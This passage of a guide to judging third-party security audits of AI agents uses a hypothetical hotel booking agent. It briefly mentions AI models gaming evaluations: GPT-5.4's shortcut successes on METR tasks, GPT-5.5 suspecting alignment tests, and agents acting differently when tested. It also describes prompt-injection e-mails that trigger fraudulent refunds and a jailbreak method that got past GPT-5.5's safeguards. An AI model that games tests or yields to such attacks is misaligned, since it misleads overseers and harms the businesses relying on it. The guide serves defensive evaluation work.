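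Whether a rule bars ties to only the audited company or to several developers matters because the main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude too many of the few people able to do the work. Suppose there are 20 capable firms, the number of organisations the AI Office selected for its workshop, and each has a 30% chance of doing other business with any one developer. A rule against ties to the audited company would leave 14 firms on average. A rule against ties to any of six leading developers would leave between two and three, if the ties are independent of one another. If a two-year cooling-off period raised the 30% to 45%, the narrow rule would still leave 11 firms, but the broad one would leave fewer than one.

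In practice, ties to developers are correlated because a firm that works with one often works with several, so more firms would remain eligible under the broad rule than this suggests. Even so, a rule's breadth clearly shrinks the pool more than its length does. There is a decent case for strict limits on ties to the audited company, and for disclosure and individual recusal when the tie is to a competitor. A tester who once worked for OpenAI could then evaluate an Anthropic model, as long as the report disclosed the tie and a colleague handled any comparison between the two companies.

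The objection also depends on the pool staying the same size. Accounting firms adapted when Congress limited their consulting for audit clients, partly because they could still consult for everyone else. If Illinois's audits and the EU's scoring system reward independence, some firms will give up a developer's consulting fees to qualify, and new ones will specialise in audits. That could take years, so a law might begin with disclosure and introduce the bans later, on dates set in advance. Desai adds that requirements should be affordable for smaller developers. A start-up that sells a booking agent can't keep two specialist firms on hand in case one has a conflict.

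### The free audit under each set of rules

The table shows how the main rules apply to the hard case, in which the security firm works for free and the software company can veto the case study after reading the report.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Is the free audit allowed? | Required disclosure | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA code, for SOC 2 | CPA firms | Probably not, under the general independence rule | A statement that the firm is independent, but no fees or ties | State boards and peer reviewers | Loss of licence or membership |
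| SEC and PCAOB rules | Auditors of listed companies' accounts | No | The company publishes its auditor's fees by type | PCAOB inspectors and the SEC | Fines, a bar on the work, a new audit |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Certifiers of management systems that want accreditation | Very hard to justify | The certifier's impartiality policy | An accreditation body | Loss of accreditation |
| Payment-card rules | Approved card-security assessors | Probably not, as an inducement | Other services and products supplied to the client | The card Council | Removal from the programme |
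| CREST code | Member firms | Possibly, if the client knows of the conflict | Conflicts, to the client | CREST, mainly after complaints | Expulsion |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories that provide the most capable models | Unlikely to count as independent | To the AI Office, not to customers | The AI Office | Fines on the provider under the AI Act |
| California's AB 1405, April 2025 text | Auditors doing audits that state law requires | Unclear | None about ties | A state agency, which collects complaints | None in the bill itself |
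| No professional regime | Most AI red-teamers | Yes | Only what marketing law requires | Usually nobody | Lost reputation, or a lawsuit |

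## How a buyer can judge the quality of an audit

An auditor can follow all these rules and still do poor work. Suppose two firms examine the booking agent. Firm A has no ties to the software company. Its two testers spend three days pasting 300 attacks from a public list into the chat window, get no refunds, and honestly report that. Firm B resells the agent, so most of the accountants' rules would have barred it from the audit. But its four testers spend a month on the work, read the agent's hidden instructions and logs, and find 12 ways to steal a refund.

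The hotel chain learns of a flaw only if the auditor finds it and then reports it. Quality mostly affects whether the auditor finds the flaw, while independence mostly affects whether the auditor reports it. If Firm A finds 20% of the serious flaws and reports them all, the chain learns of 20%. If Firm B finds 75% and reports 80% of those, the chain learns of 60%, despite Firm B's conflict of interest. Firm B would have to hide about three-quarters of what it found for Firm A's audit to be more informative.

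Firm B's ties also matter more when it reports no problem than when it reports one, so clean results need much closer scrutiny. If Firm B describes an e-mail that triggers a refund, the hotel chain can ask for a test account and send the e-mail itself. But if Firm B writes that it found nothing wrong with attachments, the chain has to trust the firm's skill and honesty.

### Seven things to check

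**Scope** is what the auditor examined, and it should match the buyer's decision. UK AISI summarises advice from its French counterpart that evaluators with limited resources should first establish who will use the work and which results would change what those users do next. A hotel chain deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds unsupervised needs tests of how it handles refunds by e-mail, and a high score on general safety questions won't help the chain much.

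An audit can also be right about what it covered and still mislead the buyer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens, all of which could affect the hotel chain. The auditor may test the standard agent while hotels get a version with a higher refund limit. An engineer may loosen a filter a week after the test. The e-mail reader and the refund tool may each be safe alone but dangerous together. The agent may resist every attack while the server that stores its instructions has a weak password. A buyer should ask for the exact version and settings tested, the channels attacked and a list of everything left out.

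**Access** is what the company let the auditor see and use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants embedded access for itself, but its point about timing still holds.

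However, access is only an opportunity to collect evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outsiders' results useful now that AI companies have promised to give them access. An auditor could have the refund logs open for six weeks and never read them. A buyer therefore learns much less from "We had full access to the logs" than from "We picked 200 large refunds from March at random and found a person's approval for 188 of them."

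Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Claims about prompt injection are easier to check. For example, one e-mail can disprove the claim that "no e-mail from a guest can send a refund to a new card". The buyer should get the claim in writing before the test and afterwards ask which observations support it. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do.

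The buyer should assess the **skill** of the people who will do the testing, who may not be the ones at the sales meeting. Accreditation, where it exists, mostly covers a firm's general competence and procedures. The buyer should ask for the testers' names, each tester's share of the work, and a description of a flaw they found in a similar agent.

The **effort** put into a test can change its result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of models' hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test did not find the models' limit. OpenAI, which hires auditors and has an interest in how they work, also notes that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate a danger. The buyer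 should ask how many days, attempts and tokens the testing used, and compare them with what a real attacker could use.

**Method** covers how the auditor designed and scored the tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, best-practice guidance completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. In the original hotel test, suppose a model scored all 4,000 e-mails and a person then rechecked 200 of those scored as failures. If two of the 200 had leaked a guest's address, the model probably missed about 40 leaks in all, more than double the 18 or fewer successes that the firm reported.

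This guidance covers automated tests of models but leaves out red-teaming and tests of agents, so it can't serve as a checklist for the hotel job. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing evaluation practices suit agents poorly. A firm that advertises a red-team test of an agent as compliant with the guidance is overstating what the guidance covers.

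Auditors should also check whether a test measured what it was meant to measure. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours once reviewers excluded successes the model had obtained through shortcuts. In 52% of one set of samples from GPT-5.5, Apollo found signs that the model suspected an alignment test. An AI booking agent may likewise be more careful with a guest called "Test User 7". The buyer can ask for a test plan dated before the work began and for the results of any manual checks.

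**Reporting** should give an outsider enough information to interpret the results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, lists the exact system tested and the uncertainty among the minimum contents of a report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but its true score on similar questions could be between 74% and 89%. Three of the forty hostile e-mails produced refunds, which by the same method is consistent with a true share between about 3% and 20%, a range that readers can't see if the report gives only "7.5%".

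**Retesting** shows whether the fixes worked. If an engineer blocks one phrase to fix a flaw, the original attack e-mail will fail but a reworded one may succeed, so testers should retry every flaw with new wording. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. The buyer should ask for the date of the retest, the number of rewordings tried and a list of changes made to the agent since.

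### What 300 failed attacks prove

Firm A's 300 attempts produced no refunds. Suppose that each attempt really has a chance p of succeeding. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest value still in play solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

The answer is about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of attempts. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

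At a 1% success rate, a criminal who sent 10,000 hostile messages would get about 100 refunds. Firm A would have needed 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the limit to 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers drew them from the same pool of messages that attackers will use. Repeating messages breaks the first assumption. If Firm A had written only three messages and sent each a hundred times, it would have learned very little about messages other than those three. Its sample size would effectively be three, and the same calculation would give an upper bound of 63% on the share of such messages that work.

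The second assumption is worse, because Firm A took its attacks from a public list, and a developer can train a model to resist anything on a public list. Real attackers also learn from failure and keep using whatever succeeds. Suppose one wording in a thousand works, and only half the time. Firm A could try 300 different wordings and have an 86% chance of seeing no attack succeed. A thief would need 2,000 e-mails on average to get the first refund. After that the thief would reuse the successful wording, and 10,000 copies would bring in about 5,000 refunds if nobody noticed, compared with the rule of three's upper limit of 100.

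OpenAI reports that expert British testers found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a tool that applied the method automatically. OpenAI recommends testing safeguards with the strongest credible attack under a stated budget. A buyer can ask how many times the testers revised an attack after it failed. If they never did, the 1% limit applies only to attackers who also don't revise their failed attacks.

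### Planting flaws to estimate what the auditor missed

A buyer can also measure how much an auditor overlooks. Before Firm B starts, someone plants ten flaws in a test copy of the agent, for example by switching off the approval step for bookings in a foreign currency. Firm B knows the copy may contain planted flaws, but not how many or which. It reports six of the ten, along with 12 flaws that nobody planted.

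Firm B therefore reported 60% of the planted flaws. If it reported the same share of the real flaws, the 12 it reported are 60% of about 20, and it missed about eight. The hotel chain already knows about the four planted flaws that Firm B missed, and can have them removed.

The estimate assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones, that finding one doesn't lead testers to the others, and that all 12 unplanted flaws are genuine. The first assumption is the most likely to be wrong. If the real flaws were so subtle that Firm B reported only 30% of them, the total would be 40 and it would have missed 28. Ten planted flaws is also a small sample. Finding six of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, which puts the number of real flaws missed between two and 26. A buyer should treat the estimate of eight missed flaws as a warning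 that more probably remain, not as an exact count.

Planted flaws also help when the auditor has a conflict of interest. Firm B can't tell which flaws are planted, so if it leaves out embarrassing ones, it will probably leave out some planted ones too. If it calls a planted flaw "moderate" when the people who designed it consider it critical, the buyer has reason to suspect that its other ratings are too low. The software company shouldn't choose the flaws alone, because it could pick easy ones or tip off the testers. An outside expert hired by the hotel chain could design them instead.

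If planting flaws is impractical, two firms can test the agent separately and compare lists. Suppose one finds 15 flaws, the other finds 12, and nine appear on both lists. The second firm found nine of the first firm's 15, or 60%. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 12 suggest a total of 20. Together the firms found 18, which leaves about two that neither found. This estimate is usually too low, since both firms tend to find the same easy flaws.

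### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the largest AI developers. Each level expresses how much confidence an audit can support. An audit at a high level may still conclude, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost | Feasible |
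|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing models from outside, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with a partial view inside key systems, logs and interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
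| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed large training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

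The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but it examined the speed of research, not the company's safety practices as a whole. OpenAI's embedded pilots last between six weeks and four months and have fixed topics, so they fall well short of AAL-3.

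The levels are most useful for interpreting a clean result. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, so a report that mentions no sign of deception is no evidence that the company was honest. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that do this kind of audit and would gain from demand for deeper ones, but a buyer can use the column on what auditors miss without buying a deeper audit.

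The scheme is harder to apply to an audit like Firm B's because it raises the independence requirements along with the depth. AAL-1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Firm B might have enough access for AAL-2, but its reselling business would probably fail the independence requirements. A buyer should therefore judge depth and independence separately. Most sellers of booking agents also couldn't afford these audits, since the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost more than seven times as much as their $40,000 test.

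### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. The start-up reached a valuation of $300 million and won a place at the accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By the end of March 2026, it faced accusations from an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, whose *Delve* alleged that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

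The more serious allegations concern the reports. Many SOC 2 reports cover an observation period, often several months, during which the auditor checks that controls work in practice. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises DeepDelver's claims that audit conclusions existed before this period ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or tests of incident response. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

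Delve denies wrongdoing. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company issues no reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. It also says that the pre-filled minutes and policies are templates customers must review and finish, and that the similar wording comes from standard lists of controls.

Delve has a point about the similar wording, because two companies that adopt the same list of controls will get similar reports. But if DeepDelver is right that conclusions came before the observation period ended, standard lists would not explain that. Delve argues that the auditors alone were responsible, but even if they were, the customers who relied on the reports would be no better off. Delve says a client can choose its own auditor or take one from Delve's network. An auditor who gets much of its work through the network has a reason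 to keep Delve happy, even if someone else pays the fee.

The allegations were still unproven in early April. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had begun formal action by 4 April, and The Tech reported on 9 April that Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company. WeMoral also mentions an unconfirmed class action. Oliver has not verified the allegations either, but argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 had already become a box-ticking exercise.

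A buyer could have run some simple checks on any of these reports. It could have compared the date of the auditor's opinion with the end of the observation period, and phoned the auditor to confirm that it issued the report. It could also have picked one control, such as the monthly review of who has access to customer data, and asked the vendor for the record of the March review, which a company that did the review can find in a few minutes.

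### Two summaries, line by line

The hotel chain now has a one-page summary from each firm.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The agent is secure against prompt injection. | We obtained unauthorised refunds in 12 ways. Two still work after the fixes. |
| System | The latest version of the booking agent | Version 3.2, with the settings that hotels receive |
| Channels | Chat | Chat, e-mail and attachments |
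| Access | As agreed with the client | Hidden instructions, and logs from March onwards. The company refused earlier logs. |
| Effort | Extensive testing by experts | Four testers for 20 days, 60 attacks sent 100 times each |
| Result | No successful attacks | 84 refunds in 6,000 attempts. The best attack worked 9 times in 100. |
| Flaws missed | Not stated | We found 6 of 10 planted flaws. |
| Retest | Not needed | All 12 flaws, with ten rewordings of each |
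| Valid until | Not stated | The company changes the model or the refund tool |
| Ties | None | We resell the agent and expect to earn $10 million from it. |

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests reading AI evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Firm A measured whether 300 well-known attacks worked in a chat window. This supports a claim about those attacks, in chat, on one unidentified version. It doesn't support "secure against prompt injection", and Firm A never tested e-mail, the hotel chain's main worry. Firm A also left out the number of attacks, so a reader can't apply the rule of three. None of this is dishonest, and Firm A's claim to have no ties is true.

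Firm B's statement about access is less flattering to its client but more useful to the hotel chain, which can ask why the company refused to provide the earlier logs. The chain can use the success rates to estimate its losses. The results for the planted flaws suggest that about eight more real flaws remain, which almost no auditor would volunteer. The chain can conclude from "Two still work" that it should not allow unsupervised refunds yet.

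The last line is a reason for caution about everything that depends on Firm B's judgement. The chain can accept the 12 flaws because it can reproduce them, but it should ask somebody else to rate their severity and confirm that the ten fixes hold. Firm A would be a sensible choice, since its independence would be useful once it had Firm B's list of attacks, access to e-mail and two weeks instead of three days.

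### Questions for an auditor

A company that is about to commission an audit, or a customer with a say in the choice, can ask:

- What result would make you advise a customer not to use this agent?
- Who will do the testing, and for how many days each?
- What access do you need, and what will you write if the company refuses it?
- What counts as a successful attack, and who decides the borderline cases?
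- How will you change an attack that fails?
- Have you ever tested a system with planted flaws, and what share did you find?
- Can you show us a redacted report that your client disliked?
- What do you earn, or hope to earn, from this company apart from the fee?

It is a bad sign if nobody at an audit firm can name a result that would lead to an unfavourable conclusion. Many good firms will have no figure for how many planted flaws they find, so lacking one doesn't count against a firm.

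### Questions for a vendor showing a report

- May we read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and talk to the auditor without you in the room?
- Is this the version we will get, and what have you changed since the test?
- What did you exclude, and why?
- Which findings are still open?
- What did you ask the auditor to change in the draft?
- Who chose the auditor, and what has it received from you?
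- How many audits of this product have you commissioned in the past two years, and may we see all of them?
- Will you give us a test account so that we can send some hostile e-mails ourselves?

A vendor can commission several audits and show customers only the best. If an unsafe agent has a 40% chance of passing any one shallow audit, and the results are independent, it has a 92% chance of passing at least one of five. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Until those exist, buyers have to ask vendors what other audits they commissioned.

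### Contract terms

The software company signs the contract, but a customer as large as the hotel chain can make certain terms a condition of buying the agent. They might read:

A buyer can judge an audit partly by the terms of its contract. Suppose a company hires a firm to audit an AI agent that hotels use. The firm will test version 3.2 of the agent, with the settings that hotels receive, through chat, e-mail and attachments. It may spend up to three more days on any problem it finds elsewhere. The company may let an outside expert plant flaws in the test copy. The report will list everything that the company excluded or refused to provide. The company will pay $40,000 before testing begins, for at least 12 days of testing and one retest, and no payment, discount or later contract depends on the findings. The company has ten working days to correct factual errors and remove details that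 would help an attacker, but it may not change a conclusion or a severity rating. If it does not reply in time, the firm may release the report. Customers will receive the full report or the firm's own summary, never an extract chosen by the company. The firm will tell the company about a critical flaw within 24 hours, and the company will warn customers who use the affected version within three working days, without describing the attack. If the two disagree about a rating, the report will give the firm's rating and the company's objection. The company will not end the contract, withdraw access or sue because of a finding made in good faith.

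The three extra days matter because testers often find the most serious problem outside the agreed scope. Without a limit, the company could face an open-ended bill. A commitment to several years of audits would strengthen the payment clause, and any marketing terms belong in the same contract. Brundage and colleagues support giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, as long as the companies gain no undue influence over the conclusions.

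The software company will probably object most to warning customers, since a warning may cost it sales before its engineers have had time to fix anything. A warning could also tell criminals that there is something to find. But if the report stays private for 90 days while the engineers work, the hotel chain could keep paying fraudulent refunds that whole time. A short warning that doesn't reveal how the attack works would let the chain have an employee approve every refund from that afternoon, which would stop most of the losses.
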